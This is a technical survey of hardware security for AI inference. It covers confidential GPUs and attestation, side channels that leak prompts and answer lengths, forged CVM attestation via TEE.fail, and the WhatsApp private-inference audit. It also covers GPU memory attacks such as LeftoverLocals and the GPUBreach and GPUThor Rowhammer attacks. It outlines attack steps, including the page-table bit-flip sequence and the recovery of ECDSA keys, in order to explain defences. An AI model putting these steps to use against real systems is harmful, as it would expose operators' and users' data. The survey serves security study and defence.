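A larger change, trusted I/O, would remove bounce buffers. The CPU and GPU would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware, and the GPU would read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Queues could then move into private memory, where the host can't read their headers. Someone with an analyser on the bus could still measure how much data crosses it and when. According to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relied on bounce buffers as of NVIDIA's driver release 590.

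### Language models and the length of an answer

Timing matters more for language models than for the image models in Telekine. Hunt and colleagues believed that the total running time of their models revealed little about the input, since an image classifier does much the same work for every picture. A language model repeats its work for each token, so its running time grows with the length of the answer. That length can be sensitive. For example, a very short reply to a long question may mean that the model refused to answer.

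No published attack appears to recover prompts, token counts or a model's identity from the encrypted link of a confidential GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that token generation produces a predictable series of memory accesses that an attacker might observe even with a TEE. It describes side channels specific to language models in TEEs as an open problem that nobody has studied systematically.

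The closest result is in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The attacker is a co-tenant with a separate GPU in the same server, who detects the victim's transfers to CPU memory because they slow the attacker's own. The duration of each burst of activity indicated the length of the answer. When the researchers fixed answer lengths in advance, the rank correlation between duration and length was 0.99 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). It fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model generated answers without a fixed length.

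Both figures also depend on the attacker correctly separating requests, which worked in six of nine trials with the larger models. Requests a second or less apart merged into one. The victim servers kept part of the model in CPU memory, which produced steady traffic. A more typical server, which moved only its KV cache to CPU memory, leaked nothing measurable.

The researchers did not test confidential mode, but ordinary transfers through a bounce buffer gave their attacker no signal, so confidential mode might block this attack. The result is less reassuring about the host, which can watch the bounce buffer directly instead of inferring activity from slowdowns. The experiment does show that the duration of CPU–GPU traffic can be enough to estimate the length of an answer. The GH200 attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues also shows this, because processing time rose linearly with the number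 of tokens.

### A worked example

Suppose a confidential GPU serves one user at a time. When the user asks a question, the CPU first sends the prompt to the GPU. If the software represents each token as a four-byte number, a 1,000-token prompt makes a 4,000-byte message, and encryption doesn't change that length. A host that could pick out this message would know the length of the prompt.

The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Yin and Wang found that vLLM makes six small copies to the GPU at every step, and the GPU sends the new token back at the end. For a 400-token answer, the host would see this pattern of seven transfers 400 times and could count the tokens without decrypting them. Confidential mode may make the pattern easier to see. In Yin and Wang's test, these small copies took an average of 1,389 microseconds each, compared with 32 in normal mode.

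The host can get a good estimate of a response's length from when activity on the link starts and ends, without counting every transfer. Yin and Wang measured about 30 milliseconds per token on a busy GPU in confidential mode. At that speed, a 400-token answer takes 12 seconds and a 20-token refusal takes 0.6 seconds.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack. It depends on the CUDA path, and the closed-source driver might already group small transfers or pad them to a standard size.

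Batching makes the attack harder because a busy server generates tokens for many users in the same step. With 128 users, the host can infer from the 400 repetitions only that the server ran 400 steps, and requests start and finish throughout. The size of the returned data could still leak information. If the GPU returns four bytes per user, the message shrinks from 512 bytes to 508 when one user's answer ends and no new request takes its place. The software can prevent this by always returning 512 bytes and filling the unused places with dummy values. Batching adds little overhead because operators already do it for efficiency, but it offers no protection when only one user is active.

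Padding also works for a single user. The server could round every answer up to a multiple of 256 tokens by running dummy steps after the real answer ends. A 400-token answer would then take 512 steps, and the host would learn only that the length was between 257 and 512. The extra 112 steps would occupy the GPU for another 3.4 seconds. The relative overhead is largest for short answers, since a 20-token refusal would take almost 13 times as many steps as it needs. Smaller multiples waste less time but reveal the length more precisely.

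### The cost of hiding traffic

The most thorough defence sends messages of a fixed size at a fixed rate, whether or not there is anything to send. Hunt and colleagues built this into Telekine, which splits large transfers, pads small ones and fills gaps with dummy commands. With Telekine, training image models took 10% to 22% longer than on an unprotected local GPU, and inference on batches of 64 images was up to 8% slower.

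Telekine needs the GPU to accept dummy commands, take commands from its queue at a steady rate and hide when each program finishes. Encrypting the completion signal isn't enough to hide the finish time, because the host can still see when the ciphertext arrives.

Banerjee and colleagues used the same principle to hide a model's architecture. They made their accelerator fetch equal amounts of data at equal intervals. It sent fake requests when it needed less data and delayed real ones when it needed more. With this defence, fewer than one in 10,000 of the layer boundaries that the attacker's software reported were real. The defence slowed the models by 14.6% on average and 19.3% at worst.

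Too little padding can leave much of the leak in place. Song and colleagues tested a defence that pads the victim's memory use so that it always touches the same amount of CPU memory. An attacker who adapted to the defence could tell two workloads apart with 96% accuracy when there was no padding and 70% when the victim padded to 64 MiB. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing only at 256 MiB. They did not measure how much this would slow a production server.

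Padding the link to the GPU would not be enough by itself, because the host usually carries the service's network traffic too. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines how an observer can identify the model and the category of a prompt from encrypted traffic between users and language models. If a service sends each token to the user as soon as the model produces it, the host can estimate the answer's length from the network packets, however well the operator disguises transfers inside the machine.

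## When the CPU side or the attestation fails

A confidential GPU needs a CVM, which holds the prompts and weights in plaintext before encrypting them for the GPU. The driver inside the CVM also configures the GPU and holds copies of the session keys. An attacker who breaks into the CVM can copy the data before it leaves, decrypt what crosses the PCIe bus, or tell the GPU to send back the contents of the CPR.

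Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM undermines the GPU's protection. They cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on flaws in Intel's TDX. An attacker who breaks into the CVM also gains the tenant's direct access to the GPU, which many published attacks on GPU hardware require.

Attackers who can forge attestation may not need to break into a real CVM. They could set up a fake one and wait for the customer to send it the data.

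### How a GPU attests to its state

On an H100, attestation works as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses on the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, only the security processor, SEC2, can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the GPU starts and loads its signed firmware, it takes measurements. A measurement is a one-way hash (a short fingerprint) of some part of the GPU's state that affects security. The hardware can store up to 64 of them. Firmware can add to a stored measurement but can't overwrite it, so later code can't erase the record of what ran earlier.
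3. The driver in the CVM sets up an encrypted session with the GPU and requests its certificates and a report of the measurements. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key derived from the identities in its silicon.
4. A program called the verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
5. The verifier asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
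6. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each release. There are two sets, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU), because NVIDIA releases them separately.
7. If everything matches, software in the CVM marks the GPU as ready, and the GPU begins to accept CUDA programs.

The verifier can run inside the CVM or on a remote server, and NVIDIA offers both. Its remote service lets a customer avoid relying on a tool inside the machine being checked.

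### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report shows that the GPU is genuine NVIDIA hardware, that NVIDIA has not revoked its certificates, and that it is running known firmware in confidential mode. It also shows whether the operator has turned on the debugging version of that mode.

The measurements don't cover the GPU's whole state. NVIDIA considered it impractical to measure every register and all of the memory, so it chose a set of important registers. Some entries, such as security events and user policies, have no reference value, and the CVM has to decide whether they are acceptable. A matching measurement also doesn't rule out undiscovered bugs in the firmware.

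The report also doesn't show where the GPU is. The CVM fetches the report through its encrypted session with the GPU, which is good evidence that it is connected to the GPU that signed the report. A remote customer has less direct evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how, on an Intel server, the customer checks the GPU's report together with a TDX quote, a signed statement of the software in the CVM. The two documents come from different chips and carry different companies' signatures.

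The customer can connect the CVM's quote to the GPU report only by trusting the CVM's software. If the quote is genuine and the software is the expected version, that software will have checked its own GPU. But a genuine GPU report could have come from any machine if the quote is forged. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of AI models, also relies on the CVM to check its GPU. The design's threat model excludes tapped memory buses and physically swapped GPUs.

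### Tapping the CPU's memory

A server's main memory is exposed to interposers, unlike the H100's memory. Interposers record only ciphertext from a CVM, but researchers have found several ways to exploit that ciphertext.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes Membuster, an attack that used memory addresses, which the CPU did not encrypt, to reveal which parts of memory a protected program was using. It captured only requests that reached main memory, not those that the CPU answered from its cache (a small, fast memory on the chip).

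In 2025, two groups attacked SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, on servers with DDR4 memory (Intel, 2025). In WireTap, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University passively recorded ciphertext and built a dictionary that matched it to the original data. In Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that changes the traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This let them read and write SGX-protected memory at will. Either method can expose the keys that SGX uses for attestation.

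The WireTap group then extended its work to DDR5, the newer type of memory in servers that support TDX, with an attack called TEE.fail. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the attack. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but the group spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and an outdated logic analyser. They assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

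The attack exploits the CPUs' use of AES-XTS to encrypt memory. This method is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who can't decrypt the data can still tell when a value reappears at an address. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness but could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel changed the method to support up to 1 TB.

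Chuang and colleagues attacked the program that signs Intel's attestation keys. It uses ECDSA, a standard signature method in which each signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The second is

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

where h is a hash of the message, d is the private key, k is a secret random number chosen for that signature, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key as d = (sk − h)/r mod n.

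To produce a signature, the program processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group to select an entry from a small table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program built the table. When the program later read an entry, they compared its ciphertext with their recordings to learn the corresponding bits of k. They recovered the whole key from a single signing operation.

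The researchers also needed control of the host's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which makes 16 channels, and the interposer could observe only one. They worked out which addresses belonged to that channel and modified the operating system to put the target data there. They then emptied the CPU's caches so that reads would reach main memory, and paused the program at chosen points to keep it in step with the analyser.

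The poster reports extracting a signing key from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM (CVM) on AMD's Zen 5 servers. OpenSSL's code is constant-time, so its timing doesn't depend on the key, but equal values still produce equal ciphertexts. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the hypervisor doesn't hide it from someone connected to the bus. The extracted key belonged to an application, and the poster doesn't report extracting the key that AMD's CPUs use for attestation.

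### A forged CVM with a borrowed GPU report

The stolen Intel key came from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. The researchers could use the key to sign quotes for software running outside any TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still passed verification as UpToDate.

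Chuang and colleagues used this to defeat NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. They tested dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software in TDX, by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed the confidential computing checks while running with no TEE protection.

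A customer who trusted these checks would send prompts or weights to an ordinary machine, where the operator could read them. Replacing the GPU's firmware or fixing its firewalls would not help, because the GPU that signed the report never handles the customer's data.

An attacker could also buy a server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign fraudulent quotes for a computer in a data centre. Physical security at the data centre can't prevent this if customers accept a quote from any genuine Intel CPU.

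### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel had also said that such attacks are out of scope, and its *TEE.fail* (2025) left that statement unchanged. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) for WireTap or Battering RAM.

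Intel had already excluded these attacks in a 2021 publication. It also offers a partial defence on newer Xeon CPUs, an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory. Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM that redirect addresses, but doesn't claim it stops passive recording. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing CPUs. A full fix would therefore need new hardware.

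The researchers reply that many people use TEEs because they don't trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. For these networks, a threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out the people most likely to cheat. An AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider is in a better position, because the provider locks its buildings and has a reputation to protect. But the company still has to trust the provider's technicians, and confidential computing was supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

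NVIDIA and the CPU makers also have different threat models. NVIDIA's includes taps on the PCIe bus, but the GPU depends on a CPU whose maker excludes taps on the memory bus. A cheap interposer on the memory bus can therefore defeat the combined system even though NVIDIA's protection against PCIe taps works.

For existing machines, Intel suggests that platform owners identify the certificates of the CPUs they control, so that customers can refuse quotes from any other CPU. Chuang and colleagues also recommend such lists, along with proof that a machine is in a secure data centre, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting both. These measures would stop an attacker who uses a key stolen from a server in someone's home, but not a technician who attaches an interposer to a server on the list.

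### Attacks that need no physical access

The vendors' exclusion doesn't cover every way of stealing an attestation key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan servers. The researchers used a flaw in firmware decryption to run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, the CPU's security controller. They then exploited weak access controls on the chip's fuses to extract the seed of the VCEK, the key that signs SEV-SNP attestation reports.

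AMD's CPUs derive a different VCEK for each firmware version, so installing a patch replaces a key that may have leaked. But an attacker who has the seed can derive the key for the patched version too. A server could then run vulnerable firmware while presenting a validly signed report that it was up to date.

An attacker on the host may also be able to infer a prompt without breaking attestation or decrypting memory. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) traced which memory an unmodified TDX virtual machine used. Their attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access and no help from inside the virtual machine.

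TDX keeps its page tables away from the host, but lets the host temporarily block ranges of a CVM's memory to manage or move them. If the CVM touches a blocked page, the CPU stops it and reports the page to the host. The host records the page, unblocks it and lets the CVM continue. By repeating this, the host gets an ordered list of the pages that a program used. This technique, called SEPTrace, locates accesses to within 4 kilobytes.

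Three other techniques narrow this down to 64 bytes:

- **Load+Probe** times the host's attempts to read the CVM's memory. The host gets only zeros, but the time shows whether the data is in the CPU's cache, and so whether the CVM used it recently.
- **TSX-Probe** makes the attempt inside a hardware transaction, a group of operations that the CPU completes together or cancels. Whether the transaction succeeds depends on the state of the cache, so the host doesn't need a precise timer.
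- **MWAIT-Probe** uses an instruction that lets a processor core sleep until something happens at a chosen memory address.

Hornetz and colleagues combined these techniques to attack tokenization, the step that turns a prompt into tokens, which usually happens on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table, so the memory locations it reads depend on the text. From one trace per prompt, they reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

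The researchers ran these tests on three generations of Intel Xeon CPUs, in CVMs with one virtual processor and 8 GB of memory. They fixed the processor's speed to reduce noise, so a busy commercial server might be harder to trace. But a hostile host controls many of these settings and decides when the CVM runs.

Encrypting the link to the GPU can't prevent this leak, because the attacker learns the prompt before it reaches the link. The researchers built a tokenizer whose pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the text, and found its performance overhead acceptable. Intel's threat model also excludes this kind of side channel, so the developers of each application have to defend against it themselves.

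### The audit of WhatsApp's private inference

Attestation can also fail even when the hardware works as intended, if the operator measures too little or the customer's software skips a check. Meta's Private Processing service, which summarises WhatsApp messages, is a well-documented example. It runs language models in AMD CVMs with confidential NVIDIA GPUs and is meant to keep messages secret even from Meta's own engineers.

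Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the service before launch. Six consultants had access to the source code and to working machines for most of February 2025. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. The full report, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, gives the status of each after Meta's repairs:

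| High-severity issue | What an attacker could do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation reports had no proof of freshness | Reuse a report and key from a CVM compromised once | Resolved |
| The app trusted the firmware's own claim about its version | Hide that a CPU was running vulnerable firmware | Resolved |
| The app accepted any genuine AMD CPU | Use a key stolen from a CPU outside Meta's control | Partially resolved |
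| The CVM loaded unmeasured environment variables | Run malicious code inside the CVM | Resolved |
| The measurement left out the ACPI tables | Read and write the CVM's memory | Resolved |
| Outsiders could not rebuild the CVM's software from source | Hide malicious code from reviewers | Partially resolved |
| The app did not check which section of the public software log a proof came from | Present a proof from an untrusted section | Resolved |
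| The CVM did not verify GPU attestation | Substitute a fake GPU | Resolved |

ACPI tables tell an operating system what hardware a computer has. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies them, and they can contain small programs that the operating system runs at startup. The auditors added a fake device to the tables, with a program that wrote a marker value into the CVM's memory. The value appeared, confirming that the hypervisor could make the CVM change its own memory. Encryption didn't prevent this because the CVM itself ran the program.

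The tables were not part of the measurement, so the fake device did not change the attestation report, and the user's app would have accepted the compromised CVM. An attacker could have used the same method to extract messages or encryption keys. Meta replaced the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, with one that checks the tables against an expected hash. The hash is now part of the measurement, so a different set of tables either fails the check or changes the report.

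Meta's CVMs turned on their GPUs' confidential mode but never requested proof that it was on. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could attach a device that posed as a confidential GPU, recorded the data, and passed it on to a real GPU in normal mode. Meta's CVMs now check reports from the GPUs and the switches between them before starting the service. At the time of the review, the reference values were fixed in the CVM's software, and Meta planned to add revocation checks later.

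These are introduced flaws, since Meta could fix them by changing its own software. The ACPI issue is partly shared, because SEV-SNP relies on the customer to include the tables in the measurement. AMD knew about the problem and recommended how to include them. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

The problem of accepting any AMD CPU is harder to fix. Meta now publishes a fingerprint of the certificate of each CPU it uses, and watches for unexpected changes to its machines. Outsiders can check the list for a CPU known to be compromised, but they can't confirm that a listed CPU is in Meta's hands or that nobody has tampered with it. Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and a record of each component's movements. They also advised using AMD's Genoa generation or later, because researchers had published cheap voltage attacks on older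 chips. TEE.fail, published two months after the final report, worked on a generation newer than Genoa, so using a newer CPU is not enough by itself.

In total, Meta resolved 16 issues, partially resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. One of the eight is that network traffic leaks the length of answers. Hess and colleagues suggested using padding to reduce this leak. Meta replied that an attack would be sophisticated and would reveal little about users it couldn't identify.

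Tokenization is another unresolved issue. The auditors warned that a hostile host could infer tokens from the tokenizer's use of the CPU cache, but they did not attempt the attack and rated the issue as informational. TDXRay later recovered prompts from tokenization on Intel CPUs. Meta's service uses AMD CPUs, so that result doesn't show that the same attack works there, but it makes the low rating harder to defend. The auditors suggested, among other fixes, tokenizing messages on the user's phone so that the server never does it.

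## How other programs read memory: leftover data, flipped bits and driver flaws

When several customers' programs run on one accelerator, the chip and its driver must keep each program out of the others' memory. This separation fails if a program can read values that an earlier one left behind, change the page tables that control memory access, or exploit a bug in the driver that writes those tables. Each of these gives the attacker the data itself or control over access to it, so the attacker doesn't need a side channel.

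### Why memory keeps old values

When a program ends, the driver marks that program's memory as free but may not erase it, so the old values stay there.

Page tables give the GPU's main memory some protection, because a program can read old data there only if the driver assigns the program the physical page that holds it. But page tables don't cover each compute unit's registers, which hold individual values, or its local memory, a small, fast area where a program keeps the blocks of numbers it is multiplying. The compute unit gives both to whichever kernel it is running, and a kernel that reads them before writing to them may get whatever the previous kernel left. If the previous kernel was part of a language model, the leftover data could include pieces of weights and activations.

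### LeftoverLocals

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed this flaw in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination, but not NVIDIA. The researchers wrote a "listener" program that repeatedly copied uninitialised local memory to where they could save it. They used it to follow another user's conversation with a language model, even when the listener and the model ran in separate containers.

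The listener captured the numbers going into the model's last layer. Because the model's weights were public, the researchers could repeat the final calculation and recover the words of the answer. SC Media reports that an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran, or about 181 MB per query to the model.

The recovered text contained some errors. According to TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs*, the listener produced "Facebook" where the model had written the name of a similar company. A few wrong numbers could cause this, since models tend to represent related words with similar values.

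Apple has since fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm has patched its firmware for some devices, and Imagination has updated its driver. AMD has added a mode that clears local memory between programs, but an administrator has to turn it on.

Protecting an unpatched GPU is harder. As TechRepublic explains, programmers would have to change every kernel that uses local memory so that it clears the memory itself. They would also have to check that the compiler kept the clearing instructions, because compilers often delete writes that are never read, and a final erasure looks like one.

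### Reset and scrub between tenants

When a whole GPU passes from one customer to the next, the provider can reset its registers and control processors to a known state and scrub its memory by overwriting the old contents. The provider has to finish both steps before the new customer's programs run. In confidential mode, the GPU's own firmware does both, although the host can see the signed scrub commands that the driver sends when a customer frees memory. On an ordinary GPU, customers have to trust the provider to do it.

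Resetting a GPU stops every program on it, so a provider can't do this each time a shared GPU switches between customers. The driver and hardware have to clear memory piece by piece instead. *GPUBreach* reports that NVIDIA's software overwrites memory with zeros when a program frees it. This keeps the next program from reading old data, but doesn't stop an attacker who can read the memory while the victim is still using it.

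### Rowhammer on a GPU

Rowhammer is a way to change data in memory by repeatedly reading the data next to it. DRAM, which computers and GPUs use as their main memory, stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. Each activation drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. After enough activations, a cell in those rows loses so much charge that its bit flips.

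The attacker reads only their own memory, which the page tables allow, and these reads corrupt the row beside it. They don't need permission to use the corrupted row.

Cells also lose charge on their own, so the chip refreshes every row at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory on many workstation GPUs. An attacker has to do all the hammering between two refreshes. Memory makers have also added a defence called target row refresh, which looks for rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers activate many decoy rows to hide the ones they are hammering.

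*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. GPU memory takes about 300 nanoseconds to answer a read, four to five times as long as CPU memory, which is too slow for hammering from a single thread. The researchers ran many threads in parallel and reached nearly 500,000 activations per refresh period.

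They flipped eight bits across four banks (a bank is a section of a memory chip that can have one row open at a time). Some flips could hit the top bit of the exponent in a 16-bit weight. Changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A single flip was enough to reduce the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The attack ruined the victim's model but didn't reveal any of its weights.

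### How a flipped bit exposes another program's memory

An attacker can learn much more by flipping a bit in a page table. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as users' data. Each entry contains the physical address of a page, without the last 12 bits. In the format that *GPUBreach* describes, the address starts at bit 8 of the entry, so flipping bit *i* changes the address by 2^(*i*+4) bytes. For example, flipping bit 20 changes it by 16 MB.

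The attacker's program still uses the same virtual address, but the GPU now takes it to a different place in physical memory. If that place belongs to another user, the attacker can already read one page of the victim's data. GPUBreach turns this into access to all of the GPU's memory:

1. The attacker tests their own memory to find a row with a bit that flips.
2. They fill the existing page tables until the driver needs space for more, and free the vulnerable memory at the right moment so that the driver puts a page table there.
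3. They hammer the neighbouring rows until an entry changes and points to another page they control.
4. They free that second page and get the driver to put a page table there too.

The altered entry lets the attacker's program write to one of its own page tables. The program can then add an entry for any physical address and read or change what is stored there.

On an A6000, the researchers found 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them in suitable positions. The search took about three hours per usable flip, and the rest of the attack took less than 20 seconds. The attacker's program could share the GPU with the victim by taking turns or running at the same time under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

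The researchers used this access to copy weights from a running language-model server. They also stole cryptographic keys from cuPQC, an NVIDIA encryption library, which was harder because each key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, so they first had to find where the keys would appear.

NVIDIA's zeroing of freed memory helped the attackers locate the victim's data. They filled the free memory with non-zero values and let the victim run once. Afterwards, about 100 pages contained zeros, and the victim's data might have been in any of these. By reading only those pages, the attackers recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Model weights are an easier target because they stay in place for as long as the server runs.

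A GPU page-table entry can also point to the host's main memory, so an attacker who controls the tables can try to access that memory by DMA. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took control of the host this way, but only with the IOMMU turned off. The IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on because it also exploited flaws in the driver.

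### Error correction and GPUThor

All of these attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. With ECC on, the GPU stores check bits with the data and uses them to find and repair errors. In July 2025, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025) reported. On cards with GDDR memory, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

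The advice was reasonable while attacks produced only a few scattered flips. NVIDIA's ECC can correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes of data and detect two. When three or more bits are wrong, it may change a correct bit and leave the data corrupted.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more flips. Earlier attacks activated the important rows no more often than the decoys, so they spent much of their time on decoys. The GPU merges repeated reads of a row into one activation if they come from the same group of 32 threads, so the researchers spread the reads across several groups. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, which let them use longer patterns. The important rows received about 6.6 times as many activations as in GPUHammer.

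The team tested four workstation cards with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank. They also timed a complete page-table attack with the old and new hammering patterns:

| GPU | Flips per bank with GPUThor | Attack time with GPUHammer's pattern | Attack time with GPUThor's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes |
| RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes |
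| RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes |

With so many flips, some fall close enough together to defeat ECC. Across the four cards, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three, both on the A5000.

They then enabled ECC on the A6000 but couldn't on the other three cards, which were in a cloud whose provider didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes the attack as giving root access (full administrator control) on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only on the A6000.

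On the A6000, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it misclassified as a single error. The triple flip and 26 of the detected errors were in positions suitable for the page-table attack.

The triple flip is more useful to an attacker because the GPU reports a successful correction and lets the program continue. The researchers could then use the same method as GPUBreach to get root access to the host, even with the IOMMU on.

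When ECC detects an uncorrectable error, the GPU is supposed to stop every program. The researchers found that this takes about ten milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can still use the corrupted page-table entry. Because they prepared everything in advance, they needed less than one millisecond to gain root access to the host. This version of the attack works only with the IOMMU off and assumes that the attacker has already learned certain kernel addresses through a side channel.

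Preparation took much longer with ECC on. The researchers spent about four days finding bit flips that would combine in the right way without triggering the GPU's replacement of faulty rows. The final stage took less than two minutes. An attacker who rents a GPU for an afternoon probably wouldn't have time for this, but one with a long-running job might.

The test with ECC on used a machine with one tenant, and the paper doesn't report stealing another customer's weights under those conditions. Root access would still put weights at risk, because an attacker would keep it after the GPU program crashed and could wait for the GPU to restart, then read its memory through the driver.

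### NVIDIA's reply

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and the company published a new security notice in August without assigning a CVE. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says operators should combine it with the IOMMU and not treat it as complete protection. NVIDIA also suggests monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and data-centre products for customers who need more assurance. Updating the driver can't fully solve the problem because the weakness is in the memory hardware.

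NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is true of the attack that uses detected errors, but the triple-flip attack succeeded with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also does not stop one program from reading another's data within the GPU's own memory, where the weights are stored.

Monitoring has limits too. A sudden rise in corrected errors is a good warning, but the researchers found that the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A triple flip also doesn't cause a faulty row to be replaced, so an administrator who watches only for replacements would miss it.

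Stronger error-correcting codes could correct more errors but would use more memory and bandwidth. Alternatively, the memory chip could count each row's activations and refresh the neighbouring rows before any bit flips. Both options need new hardware. On existing cards, NVIDIA could make page-table attacks harder by changing the driver to keep page tables away from users' data, as *GPUBreach* recommends.

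### Are data-centre GPUs affected?

No published attack has flipped bits on a GPU with HBM, the on-package memory in the H100 and most other large AI accelerators. Lin and colleagues tried GPUHammer on an A100 and got no flips. GPUThor also reports none on an A30, which uses an older kind of HBM.

These results don't show that HBM is immune. The GPUHammer paper notes that researchers using specialised equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 activations, not far above the 12,300 to 15,800 that GPUThor needed on GDDR6. But that equipment controls the memory directly, whereas an attacker on a GPU has to get past its caches and the memory's defences. The defences on the A100 and A30 may have prevented flips, or the attack patterns may have been wrong for them.

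Newer data-centre GPUs have extra protection. HBM3, which the H100 uses, includes ECC inside the memory chips, and Hopper and Blackwell cards that support this turn it on automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Since the A100, NVIDIA's server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it. The GPUThor team argues that triple flips would get past that measure, and notes that multi-bit flips have defeated on-chip ECC in the DDR5 memory that CPUs use. NVIDIA said in a 2025 notice that GPUs from several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected.

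Some data-centre cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, use GDDR6 instead of HBM. GPUThor found no bit flips on these three cards or on workstation cards from the Ada generation. TechSpot reports that GDDRHammer does affect Ada cards, so one attack failing on a card is weak evidence that the card is safe.

GPUBreach's researchers list both MIG and confidential mode as untested. Confidential mode normally leaves no co-tenant on the GPU to do the hammering.

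### Why a driver bug undoes isolation

Containers on the same server have separate files and processes but share one operating system kernel, and therefore one GPU driver. The driver accepts requests from every customer, writes their page tables and runs with the kernel's full privileges. If a customer can make the driver write outside the intended memory, they may be able to change the kernel's own data. They can then take over the server and read the memory of any GPU that isn't in confidential mode.

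Customers with separate virtual machines and separate GPUs each run their own copy of the driver, so a bug in one copy doesn't directly expose the other customers. This separation protects them less when a provider divides one GPU among several virtual machines, because some of the driver software then runs on the host.

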